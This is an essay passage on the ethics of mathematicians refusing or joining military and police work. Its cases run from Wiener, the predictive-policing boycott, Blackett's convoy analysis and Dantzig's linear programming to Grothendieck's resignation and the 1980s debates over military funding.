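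The fourth step is the weakest. Boeing's main missile project at the time was GAPA, a missile meant to shoot down bombers. If the engineer was working on that, Wiener was refusing to help with the same kind of defence he had developed the theory for. The third step is also too strong, because many people have known how to build a hydrogen bomb since the 1950s and nobody has used one in war. But Wiener didn't need either claim to be exactly right. The engineer had told him what the paper was for, and Wiener was entitled to decline if he thought the project would probably do more harm than good.

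By refusing, Wiener avoided helping Boeing personally, but he didn't expect to stop the engineer, who could get the paper elsewhere with enough effort. He called his refusal merely "pro forma". The theory soon became easy to get. His colleague Norman Levinson published a simpler account of it in 1947, and the report itself came out in 1949 as an ordinary book that Boeing could buy. Kolmogorov had also published closely related results in 1941, so others could have developed the theory without Wiener.

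### Could Wiener have kept his promise?

In *Pure Science*, the American Trotskyist James Fenwick (1947) called the refusal honourable but of limited use, "a brave but utopian gesture". He asked whether anyone who suppresses some information for fear of military use must suppress all of it, since nobody can tell what the military will later find useful.

This is a good objection to Wiener's promise about future publications, since a theorem about signals might help a missile designer or a heart surgeon, and he could not know which when he published it. But it is a poor objection to his refusal to send the paper, because he knew what the engineer wanted it for. He could refuse that request and still publish other work.

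Fenwick also asked how anyone could oppose missiles but accept the bombing of cities from aircraft. That seems unfair, since Wiener didn't defend such bombing in the letter. Fenwick made a stronger point when he noted that scientists, including Einstein, had first drawn the military's attention to nuclear fission. His own remedy was socialism, which he thought would remove the causes of modern war.

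Wiener himself soon doubted that withholding work would do much good. He wrote *Cybernetics*, his book on control and communication in animals and machines, in the same year as Fenwick's article. In an extract titled *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* (1948), he says, "We do not even have the choice of suppressing these new technical developments." If the people who worried about the technology withdrew, they would leave it to "the most irresponsible and most venal of our engineers". He thought the best they could do was to help a large public understand the work, and to confine their own efforts to fields far from war and exploitation, such as physiology. Some of his colleagues hoped that a better understanding of people and society would outweigh the harm, but Wiener called this "a very slight hope".

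Triclot describes this as a change of strategy. Wiener at first thought he could destroy his work or refuse to share it, but he then decided it was better to publicise the results, since others would soon reach them and might care less about the consequences. He therefore used "someone else would have done it" as a reason to speak up, though it is more often an excuse for carrying on.

He worried about jobs as well as weapons, because he expected computers to run factories without workers. He warned one or two senior people in the American trade unions, who listened sympathetically but could do little. Later he and Walter Reuther, the leader of the car workers' union, considered setting up a permanent council of scientists and trade unionists, but they never did.

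Wiener kept his professorship, so he lost much less by refusing than Richardson did. But he gave up computer work, which depended mostly on military money, and turned to artificial limbs and other aids for disabled people. He was most successful at warning the public. The letter reached a national audience in the *Atlantic*, *Cybernetics* was a surprise bestseller, and the cryptographer Phillip Rogaway has since put a copy of the letter on a University of California website.

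### The boycott of predictive policing

Richardson and Wiener each acted alone, but Aougab and colleagues (2020) wanted the whole profession to refuse together. They wrote to the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* on 15 June 2020, three weeks after a police officer killed George Floyd in Minneapolis. In the printed version, *Letters to the Editor*, they asked mathematicians to stop collaborating with police departments. They were particularly concerned about predictive policing, which uses past records to forecast where crimes will happen or who will be involved. They also demanded public audits of any algorithm that could have a large effect on people's lives, and encouraged mathematicians to help with the audits.

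Bowers (2020) reports in *Forensics* that more than 1,400 researchers had signed within a week. Linder puts the number above 1,500 in *Why Hundreds of Mathematicians Are Boycotting Predictive Policing*.

One of their main worries was that the forecasts could confirm themselves. Suppose two districts each have 100 thefts a month, but the police patrol the first more heavily, so they record 20 thefts there and only 10 in the second. A program that learns from those records will send them back to the first district, and next month's records will show the same gap, so the program will keep treating the two districts as different. If the police originally chose the first district because most of its residents were black, the program will preserve that choice and make it look scientific.

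The supporters did not all agree on what was wrong. In *Towards a Mathematics Beyond Police and Prisons* (2020), the Just Mathematics Collective, a political group of mathematicians, answers three critical letters and an article by the mathematician Daniel Krashen. The collective accepts the point about feedback but says it objects to the role of the police itself, so its opposition does not depend on faults in particular algorithms. If feedback is the problem, a boycott could keep away a better mathematician who might be able to fix it, whereas fixing the algorithm could make things worse if the problem is policing.

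Defenders of predictive policing had some evidence. In a Los Angeles field experiment published in 2015, patrols guided by an algorithm were associated with about 7 per cent less crime, although the researchers included founders of the company that sold the software. A later study of the experiment's arrest records found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests between patrols guided by the algorithm and those guided by human analysts. This is reassuring only if the analysts' choices were fair to begin with, and the people who wrote the letter would say they were not.

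The boycott had no clear effect on the police. The Los Angeles police had dropped PredPol, the best-known program, in April 2020, two months before the letter, saying they could no longer afford it. Santa Cruz, California, banned predictive policing about a week after the letter, but its police chief had already suspended the software in 2017. Other cities followed, after years of campaigning by residents and civil rights groups. The letter may have helped them a little, but that would be very hard to show.

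A boycott of this kind is also easy to get round. Suppose 20 people could do a job for a police department, and each has a 90 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that they all refuse is 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 12 per cent, so the department will probably find someone. It may not need a mathematician, because much of the mathematics is already public. PredPol's inventors took a statistical model of earthquake aftershocks, in which each event makes others nearby more likely for a while, and applied the same idea to burglaries.

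The campaign had a clearer effect within mathematics. The Association for Women in Mathematics (AWM) and the American Mathematical Society cancelled a prestigious 2021 lecture by Andrea Bertozzi, an applied mathematician whose research included predictive policing. *Letter to AWM from student chapters* also demanded that the association withhold the prize money and plaque, condemn predictive policing research and join the boycott. The cancellation harmed a researcher rather than a police department, though people who agree with the boycott may think it was right.

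By refusing, the signatories who had worked with the police, or might have, stayed out of that work. Many of the others probably gave up nothing, since few pure mathematicians are ever offered such work. The letter was more effective as a warning, because it brought a technical worry about feedback into the national press. Its demand for audits also gave mathematicians something to do besides refuse. But an auditor needs access to the police department's data and software, so a mathematician who refuses all contact with the police must rely on a court or a city council to obtain them.

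## What happened when mathematicians joined in, as in operations research?

One of the main arguments for joining in is that mathematicians who take part can see the plans and may be able to change them, while those who refuse, as Wiener did, leave the planning to others. A police department, for example, is more likely to open its records to people who work with it than to people who boycott it. The Second World War is a good test of this argument because many scientists worked close to the people who made the decisions.

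Their new subject was *operations research* (operational research in Britain), the use of mathematics to improve decisions. An analyst counts what has happened, builds a simple model and works out which choice does best by some measure. The methods are general because very different decisions often have the same mathematical form. For example, a model of ships waiting for a berth can also describe patients waiting for a hospital bed.

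### Blackett's convoys

Patrick Blackett, a physicist and former naval officer, ran operational research at the British Admiralty from December 1941. German submarines were sinking merchant ships all over the Atlantic. The ships crossed in convoys ringed by escorts, and the Royal Navy preferred small convoys.

*Blackett's War*, McCue's review of a history of this work, explains that Blackett compared convoys of different sizes and found that each lost about the same number of ships, so larger convoys lost a smaller share. Another analyst later worked out the reason. The ships fill a circle of area πr², but the escorts only have to guard its edge, which has length 2πr. Doubling the radius makes room for four times as many ships but only doubles the length of the edge.

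Suppose the navy has 80 merchant ships and 24 escorts. It can send four convoys of 20 ships with six escorts each, or one convoy of 80 with all 24. The large convoy has four times as many escorts as a small one but only twice the perimeter, so its escorts are twice as close together. A submarine that gets through can sink only a few ships before it runs out of torpedoes or has to flee. If it sinks two, that is 10 per cent of a small convoy but only 2.5 per cent of the large one.

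The US Navy collected similar figures. *Convoying and Escorting of Shipping*, a chapter of its post-war report on anti-submarine warfare, covers 114 convoys that crossed the western North Atlantic between July 1942 and March 1943. The last column below uses the midpoint of each size range.

| Merchant ships in the convoy | Average number sunk | Average number of escorts | Approximate share lost |
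|---|---|---|---|
| 10–29 | 0.9 | 6.5 | 4.5% |
| 30–49 | 1.0 | 6.4 | 2.5% |
| 50–69 | 1.0 | 6.8 | 1.7% |

The large convoys had hardly any more escorts than the small ones, so their escorts were further apart, yet the large convoys lost no more ships. These figures are good evidence that large convoys were safer, but they don't test the argument about the perimeter.

Before he made his recommendation, Blackett asked himself which size of convoy he would want his own children to cross in. The Admiralty took his advice and losses fell sharply. Escorts, radar and air cover were improving at the same time, so he can't have all the credit, but he did change what the navy did. An earlier analyst had not. In *Some Reflections upon the Battle of the Atlantic, 1939-1945*, Waters (2023) recalls finding in the Admiralty's vaults a mathematical analysis of convoy defence by a reserve officer named Appleyard,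 which the Admiralty had printed in 1918 and ignored. Appleyard was inside the navy too, so being inside an organisation is clearly not enough to get it to act on an analysis.

Blackett's staff also worked out how the Germans could do better. Submarines could line up on a convoy's flanks and fire long-range torpedoes into the whole mass of ships, instead of slipping inside one at a time. Lloyd, MacKay and Price (2025), in *The Strength of the Wolf is the Pack*, simulated this tactic on a computer and found that it would have sunk many more ships and made large convoys much less attractive. The Germans had no comparable research group and never adopted it. The British studies could have helped either side, and they did no harm because the Admiralty kept them secret.

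The best choice also depended on what the navy wanted. Ships that sail alone don't have to wait for a convoy to form. According to the American report, at the loss rates of early 1942, they would deliver more cargo in total than ships in convoy if the war ended within about seven months. That calculation leaves out the drowned sailors, and somebody has to decide whether to count them, because that question can't be settled by mathematics.

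### The dispute over bombing German homes

Blackett had much less success when he argued about bombers. On 30 March 1942 Lord Cherwell, a physicist and Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, sent the prime minister a short paper on what bombing could do to German housing. He reasoned as follows:

1. A heavy bomber would fly about 14 missions before it was lost, with three tons of bombs each time, so it would drop about 40 tons in its lifetime.
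2. German raids on Hull, Birmingham and other British cities suggested that one ton of bombs on a built-up area made 100 to 200 people homeless.
3. British factories would deliver about 10,000 bombers by the middle of 1943. If half their bombs landed on built-up areas, that would be 10,000 × 40 × 0.5 = 200,000 tons, enough to make 20 to 40 million people homeless.
4. About 22 million Germans lived in the 58 largest towns, so Britain could drive most of them from their homes. Cherwell thought this would break the people's spirit.

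Sir Henry Tizard, who had guided Britain's development of radar before the war, questioned Cherwell's inputs. He expected about 7,000 bombers, with only a quarter of their bombs landing on target. On Cherwell's other assumptions, that gives 70,000 tons on target, about a third of Cherwell's figure. Blackett objected that Cherwell had counted every bomb the new aircraft would ever drop, although many of those aircraft would have flown less than half their missions by mid-1943. Tizard thought Cherwell's final estimate was about five times too high, and Blackett thought it was about six times too high.

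Tizard and Cherwell were arguing about how many homes Britain could destroy rather than whether it should, although people often remember the dispute as a moral one. In *Minute, Henry Tizard to Lord Cherwell, 20/4/42*, Tizard doubted that the bombing policy could be decisive before the middle of 1943. According to the archive's summary of *Extract from a letter dated 20/4/42, from Sir Henry Tizard*, he told the air minister that he did not disagree with the policy, but thought it could succeed only on a much larger scale. Cherwell (1942), in *Letter, Lord Cherwell to Henry Tizard, 22/4/42*, answered that even Tizard's low figures would be catastrophic for Germany.

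Cherwell prevailed, but the Air Ministry had ordered Bomber Command on 14 February, six weeks before his paper, to concentrate on the morale of German civilians. He gave ministers a reason to continue and expand the campaign.

After the war, the United States Strategic Bombing Survey estimated that the Allies had dropped about half a million tons of bombs in area raids on 61 German cities and made about 7.5 million people homeless. That is 15 people per ton, whereas Cherwell had predicted 100 to 200. The comparison is a little unfair to him, since many later bombs fell on streets already in ruins. Still, he was wrong by a factor of roughly ten, which is more than Tizard and Blackett had thought. The raids killed about 300,000 people. The surveyors found that bombing had badly lowered morale but had not stopped people from going to work, and German arms production kept rising until mid-1944.

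In February 1943 Blackett tried again, by calculating what a single long-range Liberator bomber could achieve over the Atlantic. MacKay (2023) goes through the sums in *Slide-Rule Strategy*. Threatened convoys lost 1.74 ships a day without air cover and 0.63 with it, so air cover saved about 1.1 ships a day. Providing it took 3.9 flights a day, or about 3.5 for each ship saved. A Liberator lasted about 45 flights, so it would save 13 ships. It would also sink about one submarine, which Blackett reckoned was worth another three ships saved. MacKay is confident that 16 ships were worth more to the Allies than anything the same aircraft could have done in 45 flights over Germany.

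Critics called this "slide rule strategy". Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, replied that the effect on the submarines seemed negligible to him, but gave no calculation of his own. Air Marshal John Slessor later wrote that nothing could be more misleading than to think one could forecast a battle "by doing sums". MacKay thinks the naval and air staffs accepted Blackett's reasoning, since they renewed their call for more aircraft. But McCue writes that more bombers went to the Atlantic only because the Americans insisted on how their own aircraft were used.

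In a 1960 lecture, Blackett called the bombing of civilians a failure and said it haunted him. He wondered whether he and Tizard could have stopped it by lobbying ministers harder. Perhaps they could have reduced it, but they would have needed to win over a service that had planned for years around bombing cities.

### Dantzig's linear programming

A method that begins in war planning can also spread far beyond it. George Dantzig spent the war as a planner at US Army Air Forces headquarters. After finishing his doctorate, he returned to the Pentagon, where his job was to mechanise the timing of training and supply (National Academy of Sciences, 2024). In PHPSimplex's *Dantzig interview*, he compares running the Air Force to running a nation's economy. He called planners' claims to have considered all the alternatives "so much garbage", because nobody could examine millions of combinations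 by hand.

INFORMS (2005), the American professional society for operations research, dates his general statement of the problem to July 1947 and his method for solving it to the end of that summer. The problem, called a *linear programme*, has this form:

maximise cᵀx subject to Ax ≤ b, x ≥ 0

Here x is the list of amounts to choose, and c lists the value of one unit of each. The table A lists how much of each resource each unit uses, and b lists how much of each resource is available. The expression cᵀx multiplies each amount by its unit value and adds the results.

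Suppose an airlift has ten loads of fuel and seven crews. Each flight by a large plane delivers five tonnes and uses two loads of fuel and one crew. A small plane delivers four tonnes and uses one load and one crew. With x₁ large flights and x₂ small ones, the problem is to

maximise 5x₁ + 4x₂ subject to 2x₁ + x₂ ≤ 10, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 7, x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0

On a graph, the plans that satisfy all these limits fill a four-sided shape, and one of its corners is always a best plan. The corners are no flights (0 tonnes), five large flights (25), seven small ones (28), and three large with four small (31). Dantzig's *simplex method* starts at one corner and keeps moving to a better neighbouring corner until no neighbouring corner is better. Here it could go from 0 to 25 to 31 tonnes and stop. Real problems have too many corners to list, but the method usually visits only a tiny fraction of them.

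The calculation is the same whether the 31 tonnes are flour or bombs. Dantzig's method finds the best plan x for any objective c, and somebody else supplies the c. In *Reminiscences About the Origins of Linear Programming*, Dantzig stresses that planners could for the first time state general objectives and then find the best decisions for meeting them. Stating an objective in writing has a moral advantage, because other people can then criticise it, but only if they are allowed to see it.

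In the first large test, in 1947, clerks with desk calculators spent about 120 working days finding the cheapest combination of 77 foods that met nine nutritional requirements. Since then, airlines have used linear programming to schedule crews, refineries to decide how much of each fuel to make, steelmakers to choose ores, and hospitals to plan radiation treatment. The armed forces have also kept using it. In 2005, AFCEA, an American association for military communications and intelligence, linked Dantzig's work to a model for assigning surveillance and reconnaissance resources around the world.

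Civilian users have probably gained far more from Dantzig's method than the Air Force did, so work on a military project may do most of its good outside the military. But if Dantzig had refused the job, the West would probably have had linear programming a few years later. Leonid Kantorovich, a Soviet mathematician, published closely related methods in 1939 after a plywood trust asked him how to share work among its machines, and other people independently rediscovered one important special case in the 1940s.

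### Rapoport and the nuclear strategists

In 1952 Dantzig moved to the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked mainly for the Air Force. Some of his colleagues were using *game theory*, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Zagare (2017) notes in *Explaining the Long Peace* that few people objected while analysts used it for military tactics. The backlash came when strategists applied it to nuclear war.

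Anatol Rapoport, the mathematician who had been so lukewarm about Richardson's statistics, became a leading critic with *Strategy and Conscience* (1964). He thought a game called the prisoner's dilemma showed what was wrong with much strategic reasoning. Suppose two countries each decide whether to build more weapons, and score the results like this, with country A's score first:

| | B holds back | B arms |
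|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A arms** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A scores 4 by arming and 3 by holding back. If B arms, A scores 1 by arming and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by arming in either case. B can reason in the same way, so both arm and score 1, although they would both have scored 3 if both had held back. Rapoport concluded that each side has to ask what would be good for both, and that a strategist trained to ask only what is good for one side will miss this.

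He also doubted the figures a strategist needs to calculate anything, because nobody has measured how much worse it is to lose ten cities than five, or how likely a nuclear war is. His moral complaint was that strategists have to stop thinking about the victims to do the work at all, and he wrote that "one cannot play chess if one becomes aware of the pieces as living souls."

Defenders of game theory had a good answer to part of this. A letter to The New York Review of Books in 1970 compared the game theorist to the Cheshire Cat, who would not tell Alice which road to take until she said where she wanted to go. On this view, people who want to compete can learn how from the theory, but it contains no recommendation to compete. That is true of the theorems, but Rapoport was mostly complaining about the strategists, who had chosen to compete.

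Thomas Schelling, an economist who also worked at RAND, had a better defence, because he had built common interests into his theory. Two nuclear powers are rivals, but both want to avoid a war that neither chose. In the preface to the later edition of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) describes a scholar of arms control who had thought that conflict and common interest were separate things until he read the book. Blackett had attacked both game theory and RAND's military work. Albert Wohlstetter, another RAND strategist, replied in a later letter to *The New York Review of Books* that Blackett knew nothing about RAND's study of where to base American bombers. The study warned that a surprise attack could destroy bombers at overseas bases, and it helped persuade the Air Force to rely less on those bases. It may have done some good if it made either side less tempted to strike first.

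The strategists' manner still bothered people. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) reports that researchers at RAND rarely discussed ethics but expressed moral judgements when they played political war games in the 1950s. *Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence* makes the more serious charge that the strategists' analyses were logical descriptions of policies they had already chosen to support. This is hard to prove in general, but Cherwell's paper is a fair example.

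Rapoport kept working with game theory and used it in peace research. *Game Theory and Peace Research* (Simpson, 2018) describes how Rapoport's strategy, Tit for Tat, won two computer tournaments. A player using it holds back in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. With the scores above, two players who use it for ten rounds get 30 points each, while two who always arm get 10 each.

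### Who was allowed to be wrong about missiles?

In 1969 the US Senate debated Safeguard, a system of anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs) meant to protect America's Minuteman missiles from a Soviet attack. Scientists testified on both sides. George Rathjens of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who opposed the system, calculated that about a quarter of the 1,000 Minutemen, or 250, would survive without it. Wohlstetter, who supported it, calculated that about 5 per cent, or 50, would survive.

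The dispute was about matters that experts could check, such as how much blast a missile silo could withstand. But a senator also had to decide how many surviving missiles were enough to deter an attack, given that 50 might still destroy 50 cities and the United States also had submarines. Opponents accepted that the Minutemen could become vulnerable in time. Their main argument, as the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) pointed out, was instead that Safeguard would not protect the missiles, because it relied on a few large radars that the Soviets could destroy first.

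The Senate let Safeguard go ahead in August 1969 by a single vote. In November Wohlstetter asked the Operations Research Society of America, of which he was a member, to investigate his opponents' professional conduct. The resulting committee report filled the September 1971 issue of the society's journal. The committee found serious faults in the opponents' analyses and largely sided with Wohlstetter. In published guidelines, it also asked analysts to state their assumptions, keep records that others could check, and not present advocacy as analysis.

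Nearly all supporters of the missile system liked the report, and opponents disliked it. Philip Morse, one of the society's founders, objected strongly. The guidelines were better received. Churchman (1972), in *Preface to the Discussion of the ORSA Guidelines*, invited management scientists to discuss them apart from the missile dispute, and Wagner (1972), in *Commentary on ORSA Guidelines*, was impressed by them. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reprinted the guidelines in a 1973 report on computer models.

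*Reflections on the ORSA Guidelines*, a response written partly as a story and a poem, was much harsher, arguing that an analyst could follow the guidelines and still behave inhumanely. This objection seems right. Cherwell's poor assumptions would have broken the guidelines, but an analyst with perfect figures for how many families a ton of bombs makes homeless could have followed them all. Some later codes of conduct try to cover purposes as well.

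Still, honest technical work is worth having. If someone had forced Cherwell to publish his assumptions and answer Tizard's, ministers might have given the Atlantic more bombers. *The ORSA Guidelines Report*, a 1982 retrospective, called the missile debate salutary because the public had heard the technical arguments fully before such a decision for the first time.

### When did joining in change the outcome?

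Blackett's advice had the most influence on convoys. The Admiralty already wanted fewer sinkings, no branch of the navy depended on keeping convoys small, and a few months of losses would show whether he was right. In the bombing dispute, by contrast, the order had already gone out, the Royal Air Force had built much of its case for independence on bombing, and nobody could check the effect on German homes until the war was over. Ministers had two sets of calculations and used the one that supported the policy.

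So mathematicians who take part can gain influence over how a goal is pursued, and occasionally over which of two methods gets the aircraft. There is much less evidence here that they gain influence over the goal itself. Before accepting such a job, a mathematician could reasonably ask whether anyone has already made the decision, and what result would change their minds. If nothing would, her name on the report will mainly make the decision look better.

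A mathematician who joins in might also change her own views more than she changes the policy. Freeman Dyson, later a famous physicist, joined Bomber Command's operational research section in 1943, at 19, after studying mathematics at Cambridge. He had started the war opposed to all violence. In *Disturbing the Universe* (1979), he describes deciding that bombing was necessary, and then that bombing cities was justified if it helped to win. When he saw that it wasn't helping much, he decided that he could at least try to save the bomber crews. He and a colleague proposed removing gun turrets to make the bombers faster, but their superiors ignored the idea. By the last spring of the war he could no longer justify his work to himself, but he stayed until the war ended.

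## Does it matter who pays for the research?

Dyson knew that his calculations were for bombing. Many other mathematicians have taken money from the armed forces for research that had no military purpose, and that they could publish freely and would have done anyway. It is not obvious why the source of the money should matter if the theorem is the same. Alexander Grothendieck thought it mattered enough to give up one of the best jobs in mathematics.

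### Grothendieck's resignation

Grothendieck, who had rebuilt algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by equations, was a professor from 1959 at the Institut des Hautes Études Scientifiques (IHES), a small private institute near Paris. In *How I Became a Militant*, Grothendieck (1970) recalls being uneasy about colleagues who took contracts from the American military while condemning its war in Vietnam. He avoided the subject and talked to them about mathematics instead. In November 1969, he learned by chance that the IHES had been taking military money for three years. According to Gualtieri (2026), in *Survivre et Vivre*, the money came from the French defence ministry and made up about 5 per cent of the institute's operating funds.

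The money came with no conditions, and the administration had not told the professors about it. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems for FrontierMath, a test of AI systems, were similarly surprised to learn that OpenAI had paid for it. Of Grothendieck's four colleagues, two favoured keeping the money, one was indifferent and one was hesitant. All four preferred losing the money to losing him and told the director so together, but two of them then undermined that effort. Grothendieck could not get a guarantee that the institute would refuse such money in future, so he left in September 1970. He admitted that he had been negligent too, since someone with his views should have found out who was paying.

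In July 1970 Grothendieck and other scientists founded a group in Montreal called Survivre, later Survivre et Vivre ("survive and live"). Its first bulletin, *Survivre…et Vivre* (Grothendieck, 1970), required academic members to refuse military contracts and any invitation or conference paid for even partly with military money. They could not hold a post at an institution that took such money unless they saw a chance of opposing it there together with other staff or students. Grothendieck had tried to do this at the IHES for several months before he gave up.

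Not everyone accepts that the money was the real reason Grothendieck left. Some people who knew him point to quarrels with the institute's director, or to exhaustion after twenty years of intense work. A reader's comment on *Grothendieck's Activism And What It Says About The World* (Leinster, 2014) quotes another explanation, from his friend the mathematician Pierre Cartier. Cartier described a childhood devastated by Nazi crimes, for which Grothendieck compensated with a total commitment to mathematics until "psychosis could no longer be held off". Cartier may be right, but his explanation doesn't show that Grothendieck's objection to the money was insincere or mistaken.

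By his own account, he was preparing to go back entirely to mathematics when the dispute seemed about to be settled. So the military money seems to explain why he left the institute. It does not explain why he turned against research in general, because he could have looked for a post somewhere that took none.

### From military money to research itself

The second objection appeared very soon after the first. A biographical chapter, *After resigning from the IHES, 1970*, dates it to a lecture at the University of Orsay on 26 June 1970, in which Grothendieck called even mathematical research dangerous because it was part of technological progress. He developed the argument in *Allons-nous continuer la recherche scientifique ?* (Grothendieck, 1971), or "Are we going to continue scientific research?", an article he signed with Denis Guedj. *Grothendieck's ecological activities* lists a lecture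 with the same title at CERN, the physics laboratory in Geneva, in January 1972. The article makes four complaints:

1. Whatever individual researchers want, science puts immense power in the hands of a few leaders, who are bound to use some of it destructively.
2. People use the authority of science to justify unlimited industrial growth and the rule of experts.
3. Research as scientists now practise it makes them compete with each other and form hierarchies.
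4. Most researchers work mainly because they must publish to keep a job or find one. They are not doing it to make humanity happier, or even because they need to create something.

None of these complaints depends on who pays. They apply as much to a grant from a health ministry as to one from the army, so a mathematician can refuse military money without accepting any of them. Someone who accepts the first complaint will gain little by changing funders.

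That first complaint is the most serious, and Wiener similarly worried about handing power to people he didn't trust. But the complaint covers only destructive uses, and a case for stopping research would have to weigh these against uses such as medical scanners. The article's political judgement was poor. It predicted that industrial civilisation would collapse within decades, and it praised the Cultural Revolution in China, which was closing universities and persecuting scientists. It still supported research, but on farming, fish breeding, small-scale energy and simple medicine, done by ordinary people as part of their daily work.

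Few mathematicians followed him. At the International Congress of Mathematicians in Nice in September 1970, which nearly 3,000 people attended, he recruited four new members. He also challenged the Soviet mathematician Lev Pontryagin, who had mentioned in a lecture that his theory applied to one aircraft pursuing another. Pontryagin eventually answered that all mathematics could have military uses, so a researcher could not be concerned with them. This answer is poor because Pontryagin had named this use himself.

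The group did better with the general public. Sales of its bulletin rose from 1,300 in January 1971 to 12,500 in 1972, according to Pièces et main d'œuvre, a French group critical of technology. An article by Ivar Ekeland, translated by Leinster, quotes Grothendieck's student Pierre Deligne on why the campaign disappointed Grothendieck. Deligne thought Grothendieck had expected that proving the problems were real would be enough to change things, as it is in mathematics.

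### Topos theory at Huawei

One of Grothendieck's most general ideas was the *topos*, which extends the notion of a space. Mathematicians can study a space by looking at how information about its small parts fits together into information about the whole, instead of listing its points. For example, two regional weather maps can be joined into one if they agree wherever they overlap. A topos is the system of all the information that can be assembled in this way, and it can exist even when there are no points.

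The Chinese technology company Huawei is studying topos theory for use in AI, as journalists have reported. In 2021 Jean-Claude Belfiore of Huawei and the mathematician Daniel Bennequin published a paper that used toposes to describe how information passes through the layers of a neural network. That same year the Fields medalist Laurent Lafforgue left the IHES to work for Huawei, where he has promoted the subject. So far the theory mainly offers a way to describe neural networks, and there is little sign that it has improved any of them.

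Grothendieck and his students had worked out the theory in the early 1960s, so his resignation could not keep it from Huawei or anyone else. In January 2010 he tried to go further, in a letter forbidding new editions of his writings and asking libraries to remove the old ones. But mathematicians had been teaching each other his ideas for decades. A mathematician who leaves can withhold only her future work, her name and her help. That was enough for Grothendieck's original purpose, which was to stop working for an institution that took military money.

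### How money can matter when the theorem is the same

Even if a grant leaves every theorem unchanged, it may affect which theorems mathematicians look for and how much they depend on the funder. It may also make the funder look respectable, or make the researchers seem to approve of what the funder does. American mathematicians argued about all of this in the mid-1980s. The military budget had grown enormously under President Reagan, while the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main civilian funder of mathematics, was turning good applicants away. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, had started a mathematics programme that soon had a budget of $10 million.

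A funder's effect on the choice of topics is the easiest to see. In *Military Funding in Mathematics* (1987), William Thurston, a Princeton topologist and Fields medallist, reports that an Army Research Office official described the mission of the office's mathematics programme as "shock, blast, and penetration". Thurston granted that some of the mathematics of explosions is of general interest, but thought this was a by-product. Researchers may also steer their own work towards what they think a funder wants. At a 1986 panel, printed as *Forum on Military Funding of Mathematics* (Browder, Chandra and colleagues, 1987), the Berkeley mathematician Morris Hirsch described what goes through an applicant's head: "Maybe dynamical systems are useful for tracking missiles?"

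Another panellist, Robert Williams, had taken DARPA's money, which first reached him through the Central Intelligence Agency. He and a colleague worried about it a great deal. They decided to apply the day they heard the NSF had turned down their request for $25,000 to support a year of visitors and seminars.

Mathematicians who feared becoming dependent on military money could point to computer science. Thurston cites a survey showing that in 1985 the top four computer science departments received an average of $31,000 per faculty member from the NSF and $279,000 from the Defense Department. The military share was 90 per cent of the combined amount, and he thought such a department was "in effect owned by the military". The computer scientist Richard Karp, who chaired the panel, recalled that DARPA had abruptly ended work on speech understanding at several universities. The IHES could presumably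 have managed without the 5 per cent of its budget that came from the military, so dependence was a much weaker objection there.

Grothendieck's main concern was that mathematicians made the army look respectable. As far as he knew, his colleagues did no military research, so he thought the army got nothing from them except an implied endorsement. At least one official agreed with him. The research director of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles in flight, said that his office was trying to "sell something to Congress", and that naming a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology helped. Thurston therefore compared military grants for mathematics to an advertising budget, which is small but highly visible. If he was right, the most distinguished mathematicians have the most reason to refuse such grants, even if their theorems are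 the least useful to an army.

It is harder to judge whether accepting a funder's money means consenting to what the funder does. The first Survivre bulletin describes a summer contract with the American army that required only a line of thanks at the end of a paper. The contract paid about fifteen times what a Vietnamese civilian earned in a year. The bulletin expresses disgust that colleagues saw no connection between the contract and the war. But people often accept salaries and pensions from governments they dislike, and nobody takes this as approval of everything those governments do. A grant holder can also criticise the funder in public.

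That freedom means less if a researcher loses her grant for criticism. In 1986 Donald Hicks, an undersecretary of defence, said that professors were free to speak out and he was "free not to give money". Davis (1987), in *Mathematicians Challenge Military Funding*, quotes him as adding that he had "a tough time with disloyalty". Other defence officials quickly repudiated the remark, according to Karp, but it might well have made young researchers with grants to renew wary of speaking out.

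### The case for taking the money

William Browder, a Princeton topologist, gave the best-known defence of taking military money at the 1986 panel. He said that the Defense Department was spending taxpayers' money, and that people who disliked most of its spending should welcome the part that was spent well. He argued that mathematicians should take the money if it came with no strings attached and funded research they wanted to do. He also pointed out that military grants in mathematics often had better conditions than the NSF's.

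Jagdish Chandra, who ran the Army Research Office's mathematics division, backed him up. He said that the office responded to researchers' own ideas and had outside experts review them without knowing who the applicants were. He challenged the audience to name one mathematician whom it had stopped from publishing. Hirsch had already conceded that nothing bad had come of military funding in mathematics up to then, though he expected this to change. (Karp did mention a few attempts by the SDI office and the National Security Agency to restrict unclassified results in other fields.)

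A common defence of taking military money for mathematics is that it leaves less to spend on bombs. Thurston answered that the whole federal budget for mathematics was about one five-thousandth of the military budget, roughly the price of one fighter plane. Mathematicians therefore can't disarm the Pentagon by taking its money, but this doesn't show that the money would have been better spent on the plane.

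Accepting a military grant probably doesn't keep the money from being spent on weapons, which weakens that defence of accepting it. A programme officer has a sum to spend on research and will usually give a refused grant to someone else. The case for accepting therefore depends on how much better the first applicant's research is than the research that would be funded instead.

Michael Shub, another panellist, doubted that military grants even brought mathematics more money in the long run. He thought that people who set budgets looked at the total for mathematics and would let military money replace civilian money. Suppose the civilian agency gives $60 million, the military adds $20 million, and Congress then cuts the civilian grant by $15 million. Mathematicians gain only $5 million, but the military now supplies about 31 per cent of their $65 million. Shub had no proof that this would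 happen in mathematics, but in computer science the NSF's share had fallen from 61 to 37 per cent between 1976 and 1985, while the Defense Department's had risen from 30 to 53 per cent.

So the defence works for someone with a worthwhile project, no civilian funder and a job secure enough that they can criticise whoever pays for the research. It works less well as a policy for a whole subject, because many grants that each seemed harmless together make the subject dependent on its funder.

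### What the label "basic research" covers

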